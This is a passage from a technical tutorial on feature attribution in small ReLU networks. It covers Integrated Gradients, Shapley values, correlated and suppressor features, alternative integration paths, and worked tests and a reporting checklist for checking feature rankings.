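The path in this example lies on a kink, so the scores are strictly undefined. Software returns zeros whatever slope it uses for ReLU at zero, because the gradients of the two units cancel. The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.1) avoids the kink, since both units are off along the whole path. Both scores are then defined and equal to zero, but resetting either feature still changes the output by 0.9.

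Switching to Shapley values would not help, because both features would still score zero. Any method that satisfies symmetry must give the two features equal scores here, and completeness requires those scores to add up to zero.

### Correlated features

Suppose features x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row of a dataset. The networks ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) then make identical predictions on this data and on any further data where x₁ = x₂. At (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0 for the first network, and the reverse for the second. Each ranking is correct for its own network, but neither shows which feature the prediction task depends on.

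The scores can also be misleadingly large. If the values are never negative, x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) makes the same predictions again, but with scores of 11 and −10. A penalty on squared weights during training discourages such solutions. In a linear model with two identical columns, the penalty favours equal weights and therefore equal scores.

Caraker and colleagues prove that this problem arises more generally. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the model, stable if it doesn't change when someone retrains the model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. (This is a different property from the completeness of the scores.) When two features are collinear, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking of the pair would change between models and could not be stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked.

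Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, whose correlation in lending data is typically about 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. Over 20 training runs with different seeds, either feature can rank first about half the time. If a lender gave the top feature as the reason for a rejection, that reason would depend on the seed. Rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Most of their evidence comes from SHAP on boosted decision trees, so this figure can't be applied to Integrated Gradients on small ReLU networks. Their argument still applies to these networks because it covers any ranking that follows the model.

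To find unstable pairs, Caraker and colleagues train several models and compute

Z = |mean difference between the two features' scores| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

where M is the number of models. They treat the order as unstable if Z is below 1.96. In the earlier example of five networks, features B and C had mean absolute scores of 0.7 and 0.6. Their difference varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.29, so Z is 0.77 and the pair is unstable. For A and B, Z is 22. With only five networks, the threshold from Student's t distribution, 2.78, is safer than 1.96, though it gives the same verdicts here.

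Caraker and colleagues resolve near-ties by averaging over more models. They estimate the number needed as 2.71 times the squared standard deviation divided by the squared mean difference, where the factor 2.71 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance that the averaged order is wrong. For B and C, this is about 23 networks. If two features are exact copies and training treats them alike, the true difference is zero, so a tie is the correct result and averaging over more networks will not separate them.

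Reporting the two features as a group is often more useful. In the example with identical columns, their scores add up to 1 in all three networks because the baseline also has x₁ = x₂, so the networks agree along the whole path. With the baseline (0.5, 0), the sum would be 0.5 for ReLU(x₁) and 1 for ReLU(x₂). A group score is therefore comparable between networks only if the baseline follows the same correlation as the data.

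Shapley values are another option, but they depend on how one treats absent features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish marginal values, which replace absent features with reference values, from conditional values, which average over cases consistent with the known features. The two agree only if the features are independent. When the columns for x₁ and x₂ are identical, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so conditional Shapley values give the two features equal credit in both ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). This removes the instability but also credits a feature the network does not use.

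### Features that only cancel noise

A feature can score highly although it has no relation to what the network predicts. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple case. The target z is either 1 or −1. The first feature measures the target plus some noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second measures only the noise, x₂ = η. The network

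F = x₁ − x₂

then predicts the target perfectly, since the noise cancels. A feature like x₂ is known as a suppressor variable.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are z + η for x₁ and −η for x₂. In a row with z = 1 and η = −3, x₁ scores −2 and x₂ scores +3. x₂ ranks first although it contains no information about the target, and x₁, the only informative feature, seems to count against the correct answer.

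This also happens in ordinary rows. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 3, the mean absolute scores are 2.53 for x₁ and 2.39 for x₂. Guessing the target from the sign of x₁ is right 63 per cent of the time, while any guess from x₂ alone is right only half the time.

Wilming and colleagues work out the general case, in which the noise in x₁ has standard deviation s₁, the noise in x₂ has standard deviation s₂, and the two have correlation c. The best classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio

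w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂

The model gives x₂ some weight whenever c is not zero. For the plotted variances, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 makes the weight on x₂ slightly larger in absolute value than the weight on x₁. With a zero baseline, the mean absolute score of x₂ is then about half that of x₁. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and several other methods as attributing importance to suppressors.

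Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the ranking. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relation to the target, and Wilming and colleagues adopt the same definition. That definition suits someone ranking features to find out which measurements are linked to a disease. It is less suitable for someone debugging the network, because the network relies on x₂. If the second sensor failed and returned zeros, accuracy would drop from 100 to 63 per cent.

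The definition can also exclude features that are informative only in combination. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the target is their product. Each feature alone is independent of the target, so the definition excludes both, although together they determine the target.

Removing features from the network won't expose a suppressor. In the example with normal noise, replacing x₂ with zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 9, and replacing x₁ with zero raises it to 10. Wilming and colleagues find the same problem in two standard tests, pixel flipping and permutation importance, both of which correctly detect that the model uses x₂.

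Detecting suppressors requires looking at the data. For linear models, Wilming and colleagues describe a remedy by Haufe and colleagues, which scores each feature by its covariance with the output. In the example, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. A feature that the network never uses can also covary with the output, so covariance should accompany the attribution scores rather than replace them. Listing each feature's association with the target next to its attribution score would make a suppressor easy to spot.

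A feature's association with the target doesn't establish that it causes the target. For example, a network may rely on a watermark that happens to appear on most training images of one class. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

### Unrealistic inputs on the path

Integrated Gradients also depends on how the network behaves at inputs that never occur. Consider two yes/no features and these two networks:

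ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) and ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

Both networks output 1 if both features are 1, and 0 for the other three combinations, so they agree on every real case. But on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each network's unit switches on at α = 2/3, and the two features then raise the output at different rates. The scores are 2/3 and 1/3 for the first network and 1/3 and 2/3 for the second. All of the attribution comes from points such as (0.8, 0.8), which never occur in real cases.

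This doesn't violate implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that have the same output for every input, including inputs that can't occur. Shapley values avoid the problem here and give each feature 0.5 in both networks.

With numerical features, the severity of the problem varies. A straight path between two ordinary cases may pass through a region without data, where training has done little to constrain the network. On a small network, we can check how much this matters. ExactLine already gives each segment's contribution to every score, so we can add up the contributions from segments that are far from every row of data. If most of a feature's score comes from such segments, its rank reflects how the network extrapolates. Using a baseline closer to the input, or averaging over several baselines, may avoid the region without data.

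### Alternative paths

Another option is to change the path. Some methods train a generative model and keep the path within the inputs it can produce. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these methods with the straight path on ImageNet photographs. Its measure gives a ranking a higher score if the classifier's confidence rises quickly when the top pixels appear and falls quickly when they disappear. On the classifier ResNet18, the two methods scored 0.150 and 0.160, and the straight path scored 0.159. Both methods also depend on the generative model, which may be inaccurate.

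For a small table, it is simpler to use a chain of real rows between the baseline and the input. We can compute exact scores for each step and add them up, and completeness still holds. But a feature that moves up and back down along the chain can receive a nonzero score even though its value is the same at the baseline and the input, as on the detour from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

#### Guided Integrated Gradients

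In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues proposed a path that depends on the network, to avoid the steep, irregular slopes that produce noise in image attributions. At each step, the method moves only the features with the smallest absolute slopes among those that have not yet reached their input values. For images, it moves about 10 per cent of the pixels at a time.

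The method satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance, and Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove a form of symmetry. They leave additivity open. For a small ReLU network, the cost is easy to see in

F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂)

with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, in line with their slopes. The guided path moves x₂ first because its slope is smaller. By the time x₂ reaches 1, the output has already risen to 1 and gone flat, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. The feature with twice the effect per unit ends up last.

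The result also depends on units. If we record x₁ in units a quarter as large, its values become four times as large and its slope falls from 2 to 0.5. The guided path now moves x₁ first, so x₁ receives all the attribution. This problem arises in a table with age and income, but not in images, where all pixels share the same units.

Linearity also fails. Adding 2x₂ to F makes x₂ the steeper feature, so the path moves x₁ first and the scores become 1 and 2. Scoring F and 2x₂ separately and adding the results would give 0 and 3. Summing separate scores for each hidden unit therefore no longer gives the network's scores. The gradients for a single input must also be computed in sequence, because each step depends on the one before.

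Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the guided path by measuring how well the highest-scoring pixels matched regions that people had marked, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet photographs with the Inception classifier, the guided path scored 0.712 and the straight path 0.655. On retina images, the guided path scored 0.619 and the straight path 0.833. Forcing the guided path to meet the straight one at 20 points raised its retina score to 0.863. The measure assumes that the network uses the regions people mark, and tabular data has no such regions.

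#### Spectral and Fisher–Rao paths

Kim and colleagues propose Spectral Integrated Gradients, whose path adds an image's coarse structure before its fine detail. The method uses a singular value decomposition to split the difference between input and baseline into components, and adds the largest first, which usually contain the broad shapes. On ImageNet with ResNet18, this raised the score on their measure from 0.159 to 0.342 and took about 16 per cent longer than the straight path.

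For an ordinary table, the spectral path offers nothing new, because a single row of features is a matrix with only one component and the path is exactly the straight line. Arranging ten features in a 2 × 5 grid could give a different path, but the scores would then depend on the arrangement. Kim and colleagues stress that their choice of path doesn't guarantee faithful attributions. In a pilot study on text, the method came close to Integrated Gradients only when they made the components enter at almost the same time.

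*FRInGe* replaces the baseline input with a baseline prediction that gives every class equal probability. Starting at the input, it changes the features step by step so that the class probabilities approach this prediction along the shortest path in Fisher–Rao geometry, a standard way of measuring distance between probability distributions. The user no longer has to choose a baseline, but the algorithm may stop before the probabilities are equal. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the original input and at the point where the algorithm stops.

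That point differs from row to row, so a global ranking would combine scores from many different comparisons. The point can also depend on the units of the features. For a linear yes/no classifier, and without the smoothing that *FRInGe* adds for images, the path moves toward the nearest input with a probability of 0.5. In the loan example, changing the units of income changed which such input was nearest, and this reversed the ranking. If the input lies in a flat region, the gradient is zero and the path can't leave that region.

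The paper tests *FRInGe* only on image classifiers. Its best results were on a measure of how well the sizes of the scores match changes in the model's confidence, where its average was higher than those of all ten competing methods on five of six classifiers. On the tests that mainly measure the order of the features, a competing path that gradually sharpens a blurred image did better. Those tests also blur the image, which may favour that path. Neither result is a reason to replace the straight-line path when ranking the columns of a table.

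## Testing and reporting a ranking

A small network is quick to run, so we can check a ranking against the network's own outputs before anyone relies on it. As an example, take the three-unit network that had exact scores earlier:

F(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 2 ReLU(1 − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output rises from 2 at the baseline (0, 0) to 7 at the input (2, 1). The score of x₁ is 4 and the score of x₂ is 1.

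### Replace each feature with its baseline value

We can test a ranking by setting one feature at a time to its baseline value, leaving the others unchanged, and recording how far the output falls. Setting x₁ to its baseline lowers the output by 5, from 7 to 2, and setting x₂ to its baseline lowers it by 2, from 7 to 5. This order agrees with the scores.

The falls needn't equal the scores. Each fall, like each score, is the change in a feature times an average slope, but the average is taken along a line where only that feature changes. Hidden units switch at different points on that line than on the path where all features change together. Here the falls add up to 7, although the output is only 5 above the baseline. The extra 2 is the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

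The ranking fails this test if replacing a high-scoring feature barely changes the output, or if replacing a low-scoring one changes it a lot. In the first case, another feature can usually keep the output nearly the same, as in max(x₁, x₂) when both values are nearly equal. In the second, the prediction depends on the feature even though the output didn't respond to it along the path.

The replacement values in the test must match the baseline used to compute the scores. For 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂) at (2, 1.5), the scores from a zero baseline are 2 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. Replacing x₁ with 1.5 instead of 0 lowers the output by only 1, while replacing x₂ with 0 lowers it by 1.5. The ranking then looks wrong, but only because the test and the scores use different baselines.

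Even with matching baselines, an Integrated Gradients ranking can differ from a ranking by the effect of replacing each feature. *FlyHack* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 604 connections inside a visual model whose wiring follows a map of a brain. It replaced each connection separately and recorded the 20 with the largest effects for each of two behaviours in ten versions of the model. Integrated Gradients left 127 of these 400 top connections out of its own top 40s, while a simpler method based on a single gradient left out 72. The comparison covers connections rather than input features, and the Integrated Gradients path changes all 604 at once, so some mismatch is expected. For a table with ten columns, anyone who wants the effect of replacing one feature can compute it directly.

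### Insertion and deletion

Replacing features cumulatively tests the whole ranking. Deletion starts at the input and replaces the top-ranked feature, then the second as well, and so on. Insertion starts with every feature replaced and restores them in order of rank. Both methods add up the outputs after each step, and a good ranking gives a low sum for deletion and a high sum for insertion.

| Order | Outputs, deletion | Sum | Outputs, insertion | Sum |
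|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 2, 2 | 4 | 5, 7 | 12 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 5, 2 | 7 | 2, 7 | 9 |

The ranking that puts x₁ first does better on both tests. If some scores are negative, sorting by signed score suits these tests, because removing a feature with a negative score tends to raise the output.

Researchers often use the two sums to compare attribution methods, but the choice of replacement values can change the result. In *Back to the Baseline* (2024, posted in December 2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues scored 14,000 explanations of the image classifier ResNet50 with 11 ways of replacing pixels, including zeros, the mean, random noise and local averages. Deletion ranked the attribution methods very differently depending on the replacement. Insertion gave a steadier order, but 80 per cent of its score came from images unlike the training data, as measured by distance to the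 nearest training image inside the network. Most of deletion's score came from images more like the training data. On a second type of classifier, with 6,000 explanations and nine replacements, deletion was just as unreliable and insertion became slightly unstable.

A linear model shows the problem. Replacing feature i with a fixed value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is its Integrated Gradients score with baseline r. Deletion therefore favours whichever baseline the test uses. Picard and colleagues prove this for r = 0. They also claim that if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the best order is by weight, largest first. The correct order is smallest first, because positive noise raises the output most when added to a feature with a large weight. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (2, 1), where the output is 7, adding noise to x₁ first gives average outputs of 8.5 and then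 9, while adding it to x₂ first gives 7.5 and then 9. Their broader conclusion still holds, since the best order depends on the replacement.

Their remedy is an artificial image that sets all units in the last hidden layer to zero, so the network has no information about the class. A small network may have no such input. To turn off all three units of F, we would need x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which is impossible. It is simpler to use the same baseline for the scores and the test. We can then treat the result as a check on the order of the features, not on the choice of baseline.

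### Compare with exact Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values for n features requires 2ⁿ network outputs, or 1,024 for ten features. These outputs also give the deletion sum of every possible order, so we can see how close the ranking's sum comes to the best one.

The four combinations for F give F(0, 0) = 2, F(2, 0) = 5, F(0, 1) = 2 and F(2, 1) = 7. Switching x₁ before x₂ raises the output by 3, and switching it after x₂ raises it by 5, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. For x₂ the two effects are 0 and 2, which average to 1. These values match the Integrated Gradients scores exactly only by coincidence. At (2, 1.5), Integrated Gradients gives 4.29 and 1.71, while the Shapley values are 3.75 and 2.25, but both methods still rank x₁ above x₂.

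If the orders differ, look for a difference in the settings before blaming either method. Sarpong and Commey suggest this sequence:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Check that they use the same baseline and treat absent features in the same way.
3. Measure the numerical error of each method against a more precise calculation.
4. Report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

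When the scores are exact and both methods use the same baseline, any remaining difference comes from how the methods move the features, as in the min example. The ranking should then come from the method that better suits the question. If neither method suits it better, the pair should be left unranked.

### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on a fairly small network with four hidden layers of 50 to 100 ReLU units. The network predicted from seven features whether a court tool would rate a defendant as high-risk. The comparison covered 1,482 defendants, with 1,500 steps for Integrated Gradients and all 128 feature combinations for exact Shapley values. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative on multiple defendants. The methods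 disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features.

Some of this disagreement follows from the definitions. Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with gradient times input and disagreed with the plain gradient. On a linear model, the plain gradient is just each feature's weight. Gradient times input multiplies that weight by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the feature's change from the baseline, so their rankings should differ from the plain gradient's whenever these multipliers differ across features. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about comparing plain gradients with Shapley values. They also attribute to the study a median correlation below 0.5, but that figure doesn't appear in its main text.

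Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which one they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Shapley values 66.7 per cent of the time if they were available, and gradient times input only 7 per cent. Their main reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33 per cent), a match with intuition (32 per cent) and the habit of using certain methods for tabular data (23 per cent). Intuition is a particularly poor guide, because an accurate explanation should look wrong when the network relies on the wrong feature.

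### Run the code on a network with known scores

Running the code on a network with hand-set weights tests it separately from the training. For F, the correct scores are 4 and 1, and common mistakes give recognisable wrong scores.

| Scores returned | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | The code doesn't multiply by the change in the feature |
| 8 and 2 | It uses only the slope at the input |
| 5.2 and 1.4 | It uses a right-hand sum with five steps |
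| Any pair that adds up to 0.12 | It explains the sigmoid of F instead of F |

The first three mistakes leave x₁ in first place, so a test should compare the scores as well as the order. It also helps to add a third feature with all its weights set to zero, because any nonzero score for that feature points to a bug.

### Plant irrelevant features

To test a ranking, we can add columns of random noise to the data table, retrain the network, and see where those columns rank. If a real feature scores no higher than the highest-scoring noise column, it should stay unranked.

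*AGOP-IxG* used planted noise to compare attribution methods on ReLU networks with four hidden layers. Each of its three artificial tables had 5,000 rows and 20 features, five or six of which determined the class. The results below are averages over four seeds.

| Task | Rank correlation with the true rule, Integrated Gradients | Share of score on noise: Integrated Gradients | SHAP | The paper's own method |
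|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.559 | 0.245 | 0.160 | 0.066 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.403 | 0.453 | 0.409 | 0.244 |
| Interactions | 0.432 | 0.526 | 0.496 | 0.402 |

Equal scores for all features would put 70 to 75 per cent of the total on noise. Integrated Gradients did better than that but worse than SHAP on every task.

These numbers are weak evidence against Integrated Gradients, because the correct answers come from the rule that generated the data, not from the trained network. On the two nonlinear tasks, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on training rows with noisy labels but only about 85 per cent on new rows. It may have used the noise features to memorise those labels, in which case a good attribution method should give those features nonzero scores. Replacing the noise features with their means would show whether the output depends on them.

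For the nonlinear tasks, the benchmark also defines the correct answer as gradient times input on the true rule, which can contradict Integrated Gradients even for a network that computes the rule exactly. For example, one rule is sin(x₀) + x₁². At (1.2, 0.8), with a baseline of zero, exact Integrated Gradients gives 0.93 to x₀ and 0.64 to x₁. The benchmark's answer is 0.43 and 1.28, which reverses the ranking.

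Image benchmarks have the same weakness. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds and assumes that the network looks at the shapes, because the backgrounds don't predict the class. You can avoid such an assumption by planting a feature that does predict the target, such as a noisy copy of the label. If accuracy drops when you replace that feature, the network is using it, and it should rank near the top. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar procedure for text, using planted words.

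### Compare two networks with known relative importance

Even when we don't know how important a feature is, we may know that one network relies on it more than another. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes to make 100,000 images. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object classifier's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, while the scene classifier's rose from 94.0 to 95.5. An attribution method should therefore give the objects higher scores in the object classifier than in the scene classifier. Among the methods that score pixels, Grad-CAM separated the two classifiers best, followed by smoothed gradients, with Integrated Gradients further behind.

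In another test, Yang and Kim added a dog-like patch adjusted until the class scores hardly changed. Every method except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient noticeably raised the attribution scores of that area in over 80 per cent of images. They count this as a false positive and suspect that multiplying by the input causes it. But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the patch's pixels have no effect, since they may push the output in opposite directions. In x₁ − x₂, raising both features by 1 leaves the output unchanged but correctly raises x₁'s attribution score by 1 and lowers x₂'s by 1. Yang and Kim kept only positive attribution scores, so they couldn't see such cancellation.

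You can easily repeat the comparison of two classifiers on tabular data by training two small networks on the same rows, one with labels that depend on x₁ and one with labels that don't. Replacing the values of x₁ should confirm that the first network relies on it more. You can then check whether x₁ also scores higher in that network.

### Randomise the weights

If a ranking describes what the network has learned, it should change when we replace the learned weights with random ones. Sarpong and Commey recommend this check, which they take from Adebayo and colleagues (2018). They also recommend a second check, retraining the network on shuffled labels.

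One randomised network isn't enough, because with ten features the Spearman correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 1/√9 = 0.33, so a correlation of 0.4 could easily be chance. Averaging the correlation over about 100 randomised networks shows whether the mean is clearly above zero.

Integrated Gradients can fail the weight-randomisation check even when the code is correct, because the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose one feature is 10 units from its baseline and another is 1 unit away. In a linear model with random, normally distributed weights, the first feature ranks higher 94 per cent of the time. A ranking that stays the same after randomisation therefore mostly reflects how far the features are from the baseline. Standardising the features before training, or choosing a baseline closer to the data, usually helps.

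Passing the test is only weak evidence, because random scores would also pass. The plain gradient also depends on the weights, but it misses saturated features.

### Repeat with other baselines

Next, recompute the ranking with every baseline that would suit the question. For F at (2, 1), moving the baseline value of x₁ has this effect:

| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 1 |
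| (1, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (1.5, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1.8, 0) | 0.8 | 2 |

If zero and the data mean are both defensible baselines and the mean is (1.8, 0), the feature ranking depends on which one is used. Sarpong and Commey regard this dependence as a fault only if researchers present the ranking as the only correct one or don't state the baseline.

With more features, report the Spearman correlation between the rankings:

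ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. For five features, swapping the top two gives a correlation of 0.9, and so does swapping the bottom two. It therefore helps to add the share of top features that appear in both lists and the share that also have the same position in both. These are two of the six measures that Krishna and colleagues define. For local rankings, it also helps to show how the correlation varies between rows, because a high average can hide rows where the order reverses.

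### Retrain without the top features

Another test removes the top-ranked features from the data, retrains the network and measures the loss of accuracy. *AGOP-IxG* did this on two real tabular datasets, replacing 5 to 50 per cent of the columns with their means. On census data with 104 columns, accuracy was 81.5 per cent before any removal. Averaged across all removal levels, it was 78.8 per cent with the ranking from Integrated Gradients and 80.1 per cent with the least effective of the five methods. On credit data with 23 columns, the best and worst methods differed by about 2 percentage points, and Integrated Gradients came fourth.

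The paper's conclusion that all five methods find comparably important features doesn't follow without a random ranking for comparison, since the test may be insensitive. On the census data, accuracy rose to about 82 per cent after the first removals for four of the methods, probably because the retrained networks used correlated columns instead.

Retraining produces a different network from the one whose ranking is being tested, as in the collision study by Bardhan and colleagues. Yang and Kim make the same objection, and add that without retraining, the original network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Replacing features in the original network's inputs is still a more direct way to explain that network, provided the replacement values are realistic.

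### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. They offer it as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. Filled in for the three-unit network, it looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Three ReLU units with hand-set weights; output F; one input, (2, 1) |
| Features and display | Two numerical features; signed scores, sorted by absolute value |
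| Baseline | (0, 0) |
| Meaning of an absent feature | Feature at its baseline value |
| Path | Straight line |
| Axioms | Completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance |
| Numerical error | None; exact calculation from the active shares |
| Randomisation check | Uninformative with two features |
| Faithfulness and stability | Replacement lowers the output by 5 and 2; Shapley values are 4 and 1; same order at (2, 1.5) |
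| Known weaknesses | Order reverses for baselines such as (1.8, 0); scores jump where x₁ = x₂ |

The jump in the last row comes from the third unit, whose kink passes through the baseline. Near (2, 2), whichever of x₁ and x₂ is slightly larger scores 4.5, and the other scores 2.5.

If the calculation isn't exact, the report should state the integration rule, the number of steps and how much the individual scores change with more steps. In Sarpong and Commey's sample entry for an image classifier, the error with 200 steps is below 1 per cent of the result with 2,000, but the figures only illustrate the format. They ask for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and warn that popular faithfulness measures often rank different methods first. It is therefore safer to choose the tests before seeing the results and to report the failures too.

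A global ranking needs more detail than a local one. The report should state which rows it covers, whether you took absolute values before or after averaging, and how you combined the columns of a categorical feature. The checklist doesn't cover how much the ranking varies between training runs, which Sarpong and Commey treat as an open problem. A small network retrains quickly, so the report can also give the number of runs and each feature's range of ranks.
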